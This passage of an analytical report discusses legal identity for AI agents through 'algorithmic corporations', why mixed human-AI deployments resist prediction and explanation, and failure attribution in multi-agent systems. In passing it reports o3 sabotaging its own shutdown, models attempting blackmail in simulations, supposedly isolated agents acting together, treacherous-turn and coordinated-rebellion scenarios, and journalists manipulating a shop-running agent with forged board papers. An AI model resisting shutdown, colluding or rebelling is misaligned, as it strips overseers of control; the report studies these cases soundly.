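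Arbel and colleagues prefer to count each group with a shared goal as one agent. They adapt an idea from John Locke, who held that mental states belong to one thinker if they interact in the right way. On this view, a Claude, a GPT and several Qwens can form one agent. But suppose each copy of Claude wants to be *the one* that helps the user. The copies then compete with each other, even though their goals are worded identically. Arbel and colleagues call such goals indexical and recognise that they change the number of agents.

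Grouping AI systems by a shared goal can also make the group too large. Kulveit suggests that it may sometimes help to think of all current AI systems as one loose collective, because they have similar training. He compares them to European colonisers, who reshaped continents without a common plan. The comparison describes a combined effect well, but penalising one coloniser wouldn't have restrained the others. Deterrence also requires the members of a group to have some way to respond to one another.

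Kulveit thinks that similar systems may not need to communicate to coordinate, because each can predict what the others will do. He invites readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and make their hands fence, which is hard to turn into a real fight because the same brain guides both. The example is a fair warning to anyone who plans to use one copy of a model to police another. It isn't evidence that the copies will collude, since a person's hands communicate constantly through the brain and two copies of a model may not.

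### Thin and thick identity

Thin identity, in Arbel and colleagues' terms, ties an AI's action to a human principal, the person or firm it acted for. In the home-network story, it would tell investigators who sent the unclaimed Claude. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. Without this link, a court can't begin to ask whether anyone was careless, let alone how several people and firms should share the liability. Investigators may also face deliberate concealment. Users who fear a lawsuit would rather not leave a trail, and starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing somebody's identity. (Technical identifiers for agents are one response.)

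Thick identity sorts AI systems into stable units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the units themselves. Arbel and colleagues argue from four premises that courts will need thick identity too.

They start from the claim that AI agents have goals of their own. An agent that plans a poetry reading is shaped by its training data, two kinds of reward during training, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters along the way, so its aims don't exactly match anyone's. As evidence, they cite a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged dangerous ideas, and simulations in which leading models sometimes attempted blackmail. These cases show that AI systems do things nobody wanted, but they are weaker evidence of lasting goals. This matters because a penalty that arrives months later only works on something with lasting goals.

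They also argue that penalties on people will leave some harms undeterred, because supervising an agent's every decision would cost more than the agent saves. They compare the agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. Walmart often couldn't have foreseen the murder, but the employee could have chosen not to commit it, so the law needs to be able to punish him too. However, unlike Walmart, which doesn't build its employees, a developer builds the model and can retrain it. An owner who can't supervise an agent can also decline to run it. Penalties on people can therefore reduce harm even when nobody could have stopped the particular act. The need for thick identity depends on how much harm would remain, which is an empirical question.

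The third premise is that AI agents respond to incentives. If an agent can find a way round a missing tool or a slow computer, it can also take a fine into account. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models adjust their behaviour as the legal payoffs change, so a model may plausibly respond to a penalty it knows about. But the Qwens in the story had stopped running long before the FBI arrived, so no fine could have affected them by then. For a fine to work, something that outlasted them would have needed a reason to restrain them.

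To deter, a penalty has to fall on whatever has the goal. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a world in which Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, nothing deters Betty. If both twins are happy so long as *either* gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, and the court has to punish both to deter either. This seems right, and it means that a law that targets AI agents directly has to group them by their goals.

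### The algorithmic corporation

Nobody can yet group AI agents this way by inspecting them. Researchers can read a model's weights but mostly can't interpret them, and two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a legal structure that they expect to make AI agents group themselves.

An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a company that people own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners must disclose who they are. They would normally risk only what they had invested, though courts could hold them personally liable if they underfunded the company or used it for fraud.

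The company acts through digital certificates. When the company is formed, an AI manager receives a secret cryptographic key that gives it full control. The manager can then issue tokens, which are certificates with narrower powers. In the home-network example, one copy of Claude may inspect settings but not change them, another may look for useful services but not spend money without permission, and a third may spend up to $100. A bank that deals with any of them checks the token against a public registry. If the token is valid and covers the transaction, the act is legally the company's, and the company can't later claim that a subordinate copy exceeded its authority. Investigators can trace the token back to the manager's key and from there to the owners without having to decide whether two copies are the same agent.

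Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually make A-corps compulsory for AI agents that take public-facing actions, and require businesses to check their certificates. Market pressure alone would not protect a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle, because the pedestrian never had a chance to ask for a certificate.

The scheme works less well for the offence in the paper's own story. A token limits a copy of a model only where something checks it. The bank would check, but a network that lets in anyone with a default password doesn't check tokens. Even if the Qwens' token had allowed them only to look at nearby routers and take notes, they could still have connected. Unless the computing provider also enforces the limits or records the traffic, the audit trail would show the purchases but not the offence that led to the FBI's visit.

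### Would coherent units emerge?

Certificates provide thin identity directly, at least where people use them. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from incentives and selection. An AI agent needs resources, especially computing power, to achieve any goal, and the A-corp holds those resources. A manager that gives full control to a copy with different aims will soon lose them. The Istanbul copy of Claude might therefore let the Copenhagen copy only research the price of a car ride to the airport at first, then extend its powers as trust grows. Some managers will give copies too much control, and rival copies will race to spend the A-corp's assets until it can't pay for computing power and fails. The A-corps that remain should be those whose managers share a goal.

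The incentive half assumes that a manager has goals that outlast its current task and can recognise its own goals and those of others. Arbel and colleagues cite research suggesting that models have some ability to introspect, but concede that this ability may not be enough. It is also unclear what a manager would try to preserve. *The Artificial Self* reports that models generally prefer coherent identities, but different models favour different ones, including the instance, the model and the persona. A manager that identifies with its current conversation has little reason to save money for use after that conversation ends.

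In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" rather than "yourself", and several models resisted more when told that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies, but the models may also have been reacting to more dramatic wording. Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps can govern AI agents whether or not the agents care about their copies, provided that the copies belong to the same company. They also argue that companies whose AIs care about the company will outcompete the rest.

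That argument relies heavily on selection, which removes companies that run out of money, but companies can run out of money for reasons other than incoherence. A rich owner can keep a badly organised A-corp alive, and, as Arbel and colleagues note, an owner can also take the assets out of a well-organised one and close it. Ordinary companies can survive for decades with departments that work against each other. The same three scholars write in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the surviving A-corps will be "by definition" the ones that cohered. But if survival defines coherence, the claim predicts nothing. Testing it would require measuring coherence separately from survival and checking whether more coherent companies last longer. For now, the main support for the claim is the analogy with human firms.

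A coherent company won't necessarily obey the law, either. Suppose an A-corp with $1,000 in assets can gain $300 from an act that does $50,000 of damage, and there is a one-in-five chance that a court will trace the act to it. It can lose at most $1,000, so its expected penalty is $200, and the act pays. If it had $50,000, its expected penalty would be $10,000, and it would refrain. In general, and leaving future earnings aside, the penalty deters only if

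gain < (chance of being caught) × (assets or damage, whichever is smaller).

Arbel and colleagues can respond that courts may pursue owners who underfund a company, but then the deterrence again comes from penalties on people. Coherence makes the company better at this calculation, but that doesn't help the victim if the company has few assets.

An AI agent might also switch between companies to escape a penalty. Arbel and colleagues note that registration and capital costs would discourage an agent from creating a new A-corp for every copy. They promise to return to criminal identity-switching and to catastrophes that happen before any penalty can work, but their chapter of replies covers neither.

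### Objections

They do answer the objection that they treat software as if it had human desires. They say they use words like "want" only to describe behaviour, and that a penalty can work without fear or pain if it changes what the agent does. This answers the charge of anthropomorphism but leaves open whether the behaviour is stable enough.

Arbel and colleagues also consider the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to rebel. An A-corp might speed this up by giving the AI money. They reply that courts can see and confiscate a company's assets, that a legal way to earn makes rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would help to defend an order they profit from. The last reply is doubtful if most A-corps run on a few model families, as nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index do. A-corps run by similar models, including those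 expected to defend the order, might rebel at the same time, which would be a case of Kulveit's point about coordination without communication.

A third worry is that A-corps would gradually take over the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, and that voters can tax A-corps and ban them from critical sectors. The second answer assumes that people would keep their political power after losing much of their economic power, which the critics doubt.

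Other legal scholars doubt that the law should accommodate companies run by AI. Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 for banning algorithms from running businesses, because he expected such companies to be useful mainly for crime and to move to the most lenient jurisdictions. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can control access to American markets and computing power. Maarten Herbosch argued in 2025 that AI agents depend too much on constant human consultation for legal personhood to be attractive. Arbel and colleagues call this dated because agents now complete much longer tasks alone, though completing a long task is different from having a lasting goal. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl hold that existing technical and commercial systems constrain agents, and that people and the firms that deploy agents should stay responsible, for which thin identity would be enough.

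In May 2026, Argentina's government proposed a bill to allow "automated companies" that could operate without employees. The ministry behind the bill told La Nación, in *Cómo podría cambiar el trabajo en la Argentina*, that an AI agent needs its own assets and limited liability to take real risks. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI broad access to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues answer that registration, disclosure and revocable certificates would make corporate personhood a way to control AI, and they fault the bill for lacking registries, keys and ownership disclosure.

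Accounts of the bill differ on how much human involvement it requires. According to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* (2026), a human administrator would have to oversee each automated company. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who read the original text as allowing boards of AI agents. In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, said the bloc would seek to require that identifiable people answer for each company. That would give the companies a form of thin identity. But a victim who knows only that some AI agent did the damage would still have no registry to look up the company behind it.

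## Why unclear boundaries make behaviour hard to predict

An employer that has settled what belongs to its recruitment platform, and how many AI agents run on it, still wants to know how the platform will behave next month. Its best evidence is usually a test that somebody ran before the platform went into service. The argument that unclear boundaries undermine such evidence has three premises and a conclusion:

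1. A forecast of an AI system's behaviour rests on tests of some bounded unit, such as a model or a piece of software.
2. The test results carry over to actual use only if the parts, and the couplings between them, stay the same.
3. In deployments that mix models, agents, people and rules, some of the parts that decide the outcome lie outside the tested unit or change after the test.
4. So the test does not support the forecast.

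The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the second is too strong as it stands.

### What a test covers

Testers mostly examine a bounded unit, often only the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI, finds that scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) do not reliably predict behaviour in actual use. It cites medical research in which models with strong benchmark scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Unclear boundaries explain only part of this gap. Some benchmarks use multiple-choice questions that a model can answer by shortcuts, so their scores would be misleading even for a system with a clear, fixed boundary.

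A test of an AI agent has to cover more than the model, because an agent also needs a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model its tools and passes back the results. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), friction between model, scaffold and environment often makes such tests a poor guide to other settings. The paper cites work by Folkerts and colleagues on cybersecurity tests, in which each doubling of the tokens (pieces of text) an agent could use improved its performance by about the same amount, up to 50 million tokens. A tester who stops the agent earlier will underestimate what it can do for a customer with a larger budget. The two cases have the same model and tools and differ only in the spending limit, which few people would list as part of the system.

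The second premise is too strong if it means that results carry over only when everything stays the same, because no test would then be useful. The employer can move its platform to new servers without testing the screener again. Results can also fail to carry over when no part has changed. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes 2018 research on software for detecting pneumonia, which performed better in some hospitals than in others. There was evidence that such software could pick up on features of a particular hospital. According to the paper, there should be a justified connection between the setting of the test and the setting of use. The premise is more convincing if it likewise says that results carry over only when there is good reason to think that the differences between the settings matter little. It is hard to give such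 a reason for open-ended conversations with a language model, because nobody knows in advance what people will type.

With this repair, the argument supports the weaker conclusion that testing the model isn't enough by itself. A fuzzy boundary alone makes prediction only a little harder, because a forecaster who knows how the sentiment dashboard influences interviews can include that influence without deciding whether the dashboard is part of the system. A dynamic boundary causes more trouble, since the tested arrangement may no longer exist. If the change is also undocumented, nobody knows that the test needs repeating.

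### A reviewer who catches fewer errors

Suppose a model errs in 5% of cases and a human reviewer catches 90% of the errors. One error in ten gets past her, so 0.5% of cases end with an uncorrected error. If she comes to catch only 40%, six errors in ten get past her and 3% of cases end badly. That is six times as many, with an unchanged model. In general,

uncorrected errors = (model's error rate) × (1 − share that the reviewer catches).

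| Model's error rate | Share of errors caught | Uncorrected errors | Per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% | 50 |
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 300 |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.5% | 150 |
| 0.83% | 40% | 0.5% | 50 |

A vendor that halved its model's error rate could truthfully announce an improvement while its customers had three times as many uncorrected errors as when the reviewer was careful. The vendor would have to cut the error rate to about a sixth of its original level to bring uncorrected errors back down to that earlier number.

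The reviewer need not have become any worse at reading. On the recruitment platform, the recruiters may still catch 90% of the screener's mistakes in the files they open. If those files contain only 44% of the mistakes, the recruiters catch about 40% overall, and a test of their skill would give the same result as it did in March. (Why reviewers come to defer to software is a separate subject.)

The calculation leaves out the errors the reviewer introduces. If she overturns 1% of the model's correct outputs, she adds errors in 0.95% of cases, which is more than the 0.5% she lets through. A forecast therefore needs at least the model's error rate, the share of those errors she misses, and the share of correct outputs she overturns. Testing the model alone measures only the first.

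### People and models together

The reviewer's numbers were invented, but several experiments have compared models alone with people who use them. Bean and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study in which 1,298 members of the public worked on ten medical scenarios, some with the help of three language models. They had to identify what might be wrong and decide what kind of care was appropriate. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* reports that the models did well alone. But the people who used them chose the right kind of care no more often than a control group and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions.

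Bean and colleagues found that information got lost in the exchange and that participants had trouble using the models' suggestions. A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a user describes the symptoms fully enough in 70% of cases, the model gives the right answer in 95% of those, and the user acts on the right answer 60% of the time. Testing the model on complete written cases measures only the 95%. If all three steps have to go well, the result is right in 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 40%, of cases, and a perfect model would raise this only to 42%.

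The participants weren't ill, and people might describe their own symptoms more carefully than those in a scenario. But expertise doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to a language model did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than physicians with only conventional resources, although the model performed strongly alone. The trial included only 50 physicians, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

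*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to outperform the humans alone when the humans were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

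Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The agents may have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

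Combinations are hard to predict because their results vary widely, which neither average shows. If every combination did exactly 0.35 standard deviations worse than its better member, forecasting would be easy. In the 2026 analysis, over 90% of the variation reflected real differences between the results rather than chance. An employer that knows only the average therefore can't tell whether the screener will help or hinder its own recruiters. It might make a better prediction by looking at how the work is organised, since combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. But that comparison was exploratory, and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

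### One shop, two sets of customers

Project Vend is a less clear-cut case, but it involved real money. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop, a fridge with some baskets on top, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs had already tested models in a simulated vending business. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over a chat application. It lost money, sold tungsten cubes for less than they had cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were staff, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

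Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company used newer models and better tools. The agent could always see what an item had cost, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its manager. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but Anthropic also reports that the staff who bought from the agent had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which may explain part of the improvement.

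Anthropic then let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try both set-ups. Joanna Stern's account for the Journal, which To Vima also carries, covers three weeks in late 2025. The older set-up was strict when it had only a handful of customers, but then nearly 70 journalists joined. One persuaded the agent, over more than 140 messages, to make everything free, and another invented a company rule that required it to stop charging. The agent bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave them away, and was soon more than $1,000 down. The newer set-up refused such requests until a journalist produced forged board papers suspending the manager's authority. Both agents accepted the papers, and everything was free again.

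*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that the same system that had improved in Anthropic's offices lost over $1,000 at the Journal. Stern reports that the loss happened under the older set-up and gives no separate figure for the newer one. Still, the newer set-up did much better in the office and gave its stock away in the newsroom, so anyone who predicted its newsroom behaviour from its office performance would have been badly wrong.

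It is harder to say why. The newsroom's customers were more determined, but Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the agent lost track of its instructions as the conversation grew. The two may be connected, since persistent customers make for long conversations. Each set-up had only one trial there. The details may also already be out of date, since *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026. Customers are normally part of a shop's environment, but here they could talk the agent into changing its prices. This coupled them strongly to the result, and a test with easy-going customers would not have measured that coupling.

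The manager was also a weaker safeguard than it seemed. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. This matters for the reviewer calculation because a reviewer that runs on the same model may catch many errors but still miss the ones that model tends to make.

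### Predictions that change what they predict

A feedback loop exists when a system's output changes something that later affects its input. Suppose the recruitment vendor trains its next screening model on records of whom the employer hired. Applicants whose files nobody opened appear in the records as rejections. The new model learns to rank similar applicants low, and the recruiters open even fewer of their files. Each model may predict the employer's decisions well because its ranking helps cause them.

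Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys the field. In one of its examples, a navigation app sends everybody leaving a concert down the same quick road, which soon jams. In another, American schools predict which students may not graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, those students graduate and the forecast turns out wrong.

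They also discuss a bank that charges more interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. Suppose all customers are alike and the actual default rate is 5% plus half the predicted rate. If the bank predicts 5%, then 7.5% of customers default. If it then predicts 7.5%, 8.75% default. With further updates, both rates approach 10%, where they match. Such a prediction is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best prediction for the data it produces. The model would look accurate in the bank's records, even though the bank's own interest rates cause half of the defaults.

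A stable prediction isn't necessarily the best one. Call the prediction p and the actual default rate q, and count each default as 1 and each repayment as 0. The average squared error is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p².

Since q = 0.05 + 0.5p in this example, the average error is 0.05 + 0.4p. It is 0.09 at the stable prediction of 10%, but only 0.05 at a prediction of zero. The bank would therefore do better by its own measure if it predicted that nobody would default. That prediction is false, but it keeps interest low and defaults at 5%. Kehrenberg and colleagues call a prediction performatively optimal if it has the lowest error on the data that result from making it.

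Sometimes repeated updating never settles on an accurate forecast. Suppose that when the navigation app predicts a journey of t minutes, drivers' responses make the journey actually take 50 − 1.5t minutes. A forecast of 20 minutes would come true. But an app that starts at 18 and uses the last observed time as its next forecast will predict 18, then 23, then 15.5, then 26.75, and its errors will keep growing.

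Cases like this led the economist Oskar Morgenstern to argue in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that forecasts can influence events and still match them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently, however abruptly people respond to them. The forecasts are calibrated, so events given a 70% chance, for example, happen 70% of the time.

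So feedback alone doesn't make a system unpredictable. But the algorithm produces a finished predictor that stays calibrated only if people keep responding as they did while it was learning. If the app's owner adds a feature that books parking spaces, drivers may respond differently, and then the guarantee no longer applies. Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecast can be useless, because it can match the outcomes perfectly and still explain none of the variation between people.

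### Does adaptive AI bring more unintended consequences?

Artificial agents can change their own behaviour in response to their inputs, and van de Poel's account of them suggests that prediction will get harder as they spread. *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (van de Poel, 2023) gives three reasons why a technology has unintended effects. Its developers or users may have been careless, they may have been ignorant of something they couldn't reasonably have known, or the outcome may have been indeterminate because it depended on events or choices still to come. Van de Poel argues that AI systems suffer more from ignorance and indeterminacy than traditional systems do, because an AI system's properties depend on how it evolves as well as on its design.

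Distinguishing ignorance from indeterminacy is useful because more testing helps only with ignorance. A better test in March could have shown how the new screener ranks applicants with career gaps, but no test then could have shown that in the autumn the recruiters would stop reading low-ranked files, because the habit didn't exist yet.

Van de Poel's comparison with traditional systems is conceptual, and he does not count unintended consequences on either side. Whether it holds also depends on what the AI replaces. A screener with fixed parameters is more consistent than a tired recruiter, so replacing the recruiter can remove some indeterminacy. The claim is more plausible for agents that keep notes, use tools and respond to one another. It can even be wrong to assume that such agents are separate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*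 (2026) found that OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated acted together in a July 2026 evaluation.

He also warns that building more elaborate systems to gain control often leads to tighter coupling and more surprises. Project Vend is a small example. Anthropic added the manager to impose discipline, but some mornings its staff found that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

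Paz (2025) takes a stronger position in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*. He argues that AI systems are parts of complex adaptive systems with unstable boundaries, where harm emerges from interactions and people adapt to whatever rules a regulator makes. He concludes that no refinement of risk assessment will fix this, because the problem lies in the nature of these systems and not in how much we know about them. But he bases his case on general properties of complex systems and doesn't measure how strong those properties are in any AI deployment. Perdomo's result is a reason for caution, since it shows that a forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. How fast their reactions change matters more than whether they react, and that has to be measured case by case.

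### Averages, larger tests and narrower settings

Someone who accepts all this could still reply that totals are often steadier than their parts. An insurer can set a premium without knowing which house will burn down. In Simon's nearly decomposable systems, too, a few aggregate figures are enough for long-run forecasts. Vaccaro and colleagues' two analyses partly support this reply. They drew on almost entirely different experiments and different kinds of AI, yet both found that people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

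The average error rate across hospitals is steady only if the hospitals don't all do badly at the same time. Suppose 100 hospitals use the model with a 5% error rate, each with its own reviewers, and each year every hospital has a 10% chance that its reviewers catch only 40% of errors instead of the usual 90%. If these lapses are independent, about ten hospitals have one each year, and the average rate of uncorrected errors stays close to 0.75%. If a change to software that all the hospitals share causes the lapses, they happen everywhere in the same year. The long-run average is still 0.75%, but the rate at every hospital is 0.5% in about nine years out of ten and 3% in the other. Shared models and vendors make simultaneous lapses more likely. Even a steady average is little help to a patient who wants to know the error rate at one hospital.

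Testers can also enlarge the unit they test. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) criticises evaluations that focus on the model and overlook how people adapt to it, misuse it or rely on it too much. It proposes specifying the context of use before evaluating. In the reviewer's case, this would take fairly little work. The employer could plant 20 known errors among the files each month. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors would find about 18, and one who catches 40% would find about eight, so even this small sample would usually reveal the change.

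*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) also counts the means of evaluation, such as logs and definitions of failure, as part of the AI system. It does so because it may be impossible to find out later which files the recruiters opened if nobody decided before deployment to record this.

Larger tests answer much of the original argument, but they are expensive and go out of date. If five parts of a deployment can each be in one of three versions, there are 3⁵, or 243, combinations, and nobody will run a study with human participants on each. Project Vend moved from a simulation to an office to a newsroom, and the testers found new failures at each step. The employer can test only the arrangements it has thought of, so it also needs to check the system repeatedly while it is in use. Those checks detect a change only after it has happened, which is good enough for a snack shop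 but may be too late for a hospital.

The remaining option is to restrict the setting until it resembles the test. The employer could fix the model version, limit the tools and block any rejection that a recruiter hasn't approved. Restriction also helps with models whose workings nobody understands. It can make forecasts safer without making them more precise. If an agent can't spend more than $100, its owner knows the most it can spend, but not what it will buy. But the people and agents being restricted must not be able to change the limit. At the Journal, the manager's authority over prices depended on what the two agents believed, so a forged document was enough to override it. A minimum price in the checkout software, which neither agent could change, would still have applied after the forgery.

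## Why unclear boundaries make a system hard to understand

A minimum price in the checkout software would have let the shop's owner predict the most the agent could lose on a sale, but it wouldn't have helped the owner understand why the agent kept giving things away. Understanding an outcome means knowing what it depended on, and therefore what would have changed it.

People can predict what a system will do without understanding it. A recruiter who has watched the screener for a year may correctly predict that it will rank most career changers low, without knowing what in their files lowers the score. People can also understand a system and still be unable to predict its results. Suppose the employer replaced the screener with a published formula that gave two points for each year of experience and five for a relevant certificate, and then interviewed the forty applicants with the highest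 scores. Everybody would understand how a rejection came about. But on Monday nobody could tell an applicant with 23 points whether she would get an interview, because that depends on who else applies by Friday.

An insurer may need only the prediction, but an applicant who wants to challenge a rejection, or an engineer who wants to prevent another, needs to understand why it happened.

### One rejected applicant

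Suppose Ines applies for a job in December, and her file shows two years out of work. The screener ranks her 57th of 200 applicants. No recruiter opens her file, but one approves a rejection message, which the assistant then sends. Someone who asks why Ines was rejected could want any of three explanations.

One is an explanation of the model's output, here her rank. The vendor could run the screener on a copy of her file without the career gap. If the copy came 31st, the gap lowered her rank by 26 places.

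Another explanation covers the deployment's decision. In May a rank of 57th would have done Ines little harm, because a recruiter would have opened her file anyway and read her reasons for the gap. By December the same rank was enough to exclude her. The explanation therefore has to include the recruiters' habit of stopping at the fortieth file and their ability to approve a rejection without opening the candidate's file.

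The third is an explanation of a pattern of outcomes, such as why so few people with career gaps get interviews. Her case alone can't provide this, since one rejection could be part of a fair pattern or an unfair one. Somebody has to compare many applicants, probably over several months.

Kudina and van de Poel complain that people talk about "explainable AI" as if explainability depended only on the technology. On the platform that is nearly true of the rank, but not of the decision or the pattern. Different parties also hold the information that each explanation needs:

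| What needs explaining | Held by the vendor | Held by the employer | Held elsewhere, or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's rank | The screener's parameters and training data | Her application | Ines knows the reason for the gap |
| Her rejection | The platform's log of opened files | The written rule, the approval log and the recruiters' account of their habit | Probably no record of when the habit began |
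| The pattern | Dates of model changes and results at other customers | Interview and hiring results | Perhaps no record of which applicants had gaps |

(What the law requires these firms to tell one another is a separate matter.)

A dynamic boundary can make a past decision impossible to explain, even when everybody cooperates. If the vendor replaces the screener in January and doesn't keep the old version, nobody can rerun Ines's application on the model that ranked it. A fuzzy boundary makes it unclear how far an explanation should go. Suppose the recruiters stopped reading low-ranked files because applications doubled after the employer advertised on a new website. The advertisement helped cause Ines's rejection, but no further fact would settle whether it belongs in an explanation of how the hiring system works.

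### Do the parts explain the whole?

Explaining each part of the platform in turn may not be enough to explain the platform's decisions. An explanation of a part covers how its output depends on its input, but the platform's decisions also depend on where each output goes and what the recipient does with it. Someone could therefore explain the screener and the recruiters perfectly and still miss an effect that arises only when the two work together.

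Suppose 50 of the 200 people who apply each month have career gaps, and recruiters who read every file would interview six of those 50 whatever the ranking. The old screener put five of those six in the top 40, and the new one puts only two there. The table gives the number who get interviews under each arrangement.

| | Recruiters read every file | Recruiters read only the top forty |
|---|---|---|
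| Old screener | 6 | 5 |
| New screener | 6 | 2 |

A test of the new screener in March, when recruiters read everything, would have found no loss of interviews. A test of the reading habit with the old screener would have found a loss of one. Together these predict a loss of one, but the actual loss is four. There is also no single correct way to divide the four between the two changes. The screener changed first and caused no loss until the habit changed, so in that order the habit accounts for all four. If the habit had changed first, it would have accounted for one and the screener for three.

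With records of every input, output, model version and click, the engineer could follow Ines's application from beginning to end, which would often be enough to explain a single decision. But the table also includes an arrangement that never occurred, the old screener with recruiters who read only the top forty, so records alone can't fill that cell. The engineer could fill it by rerunning the old screener on December's applications, if the vendor kept it, and counting who would have reached the top forty. Records would therefore explain more if she also had the means to rerun the system. Rerunning is harder with people than with software, because a recruiter can't go back to how she read files in March.

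### Tracing failures in multi-agent systems

The reply has been tested fairly directly in multi-agent systems, where several AI agents take turns on one task. These systems are an easier case than the platform because the software numbers every step and the result can usually be checked against a correct answer.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 such systems. The agents were trying to answer practical questions that required web searches and similar work. For each failure, the researchers wanted to identify the agent responsible and the decisive step. The decisive step is the earliest one for which the run would have succeeded if someone had replaced that step with a correct one and adjusted the later steps to fit.

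*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the collection. At step 12 an agent retrieved a table of film rankings. The decisive mistake came at step 16, when another agent misread the table and left out the film *Demon Slayer*. It became visible at step 19, when the system reported that two lists had five films in common instead of six.

Three experts annotated the failures for Zhang and colleagues. They divided the failures among themselves, named an agent, a step and a reason for each one, and flagged any answer they doubted. Then they discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed, and checked one another's work. This took about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure, and each expert doubted between 15% and 30% of their own answers.

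The researchers then asked language models to do the same job in three ways. A model could read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stop at the first mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for identifying the step, with an average accuracy of 14.2%, compared with about 12% for picking a step at random.

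A method can name the right agent and still miss that agent's decisive mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, reading whole logs from the hand-built system in the collection, named the right agent in about 60% of cases but the step with the decisive mistake in only 7%. The methods were more useful for finding patterns. Across all the logs from that system, each of Zhang and colleagues' three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault.

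Later results are much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the task to newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which found the right step in 43% to 52% of the shorter logs and 25% to 39% of the longer ones. The percentages imply that there were only 28 longer logs, so each one changes the score by almost four points. Deng and colleagues' method maps which earlier steps each step took information from, then traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards along those links. At best, it found the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the right step in 52.7%.

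On a newer collection, Who&When Pro, the same method found up to 80.3% of the steps. But researchers inserted the errors in this collection, and even the simplest method, in which a model reads the whole log at once, did well on it. One model's score with that method rose from 17.9% on the original failures to 69.7% on the new ones. Inserted errors may be easier to spot, or the original labels may be more open to dispute. Either way, the higher scores are a poor guide to how often a developer would find the cause of an ordinary failure.

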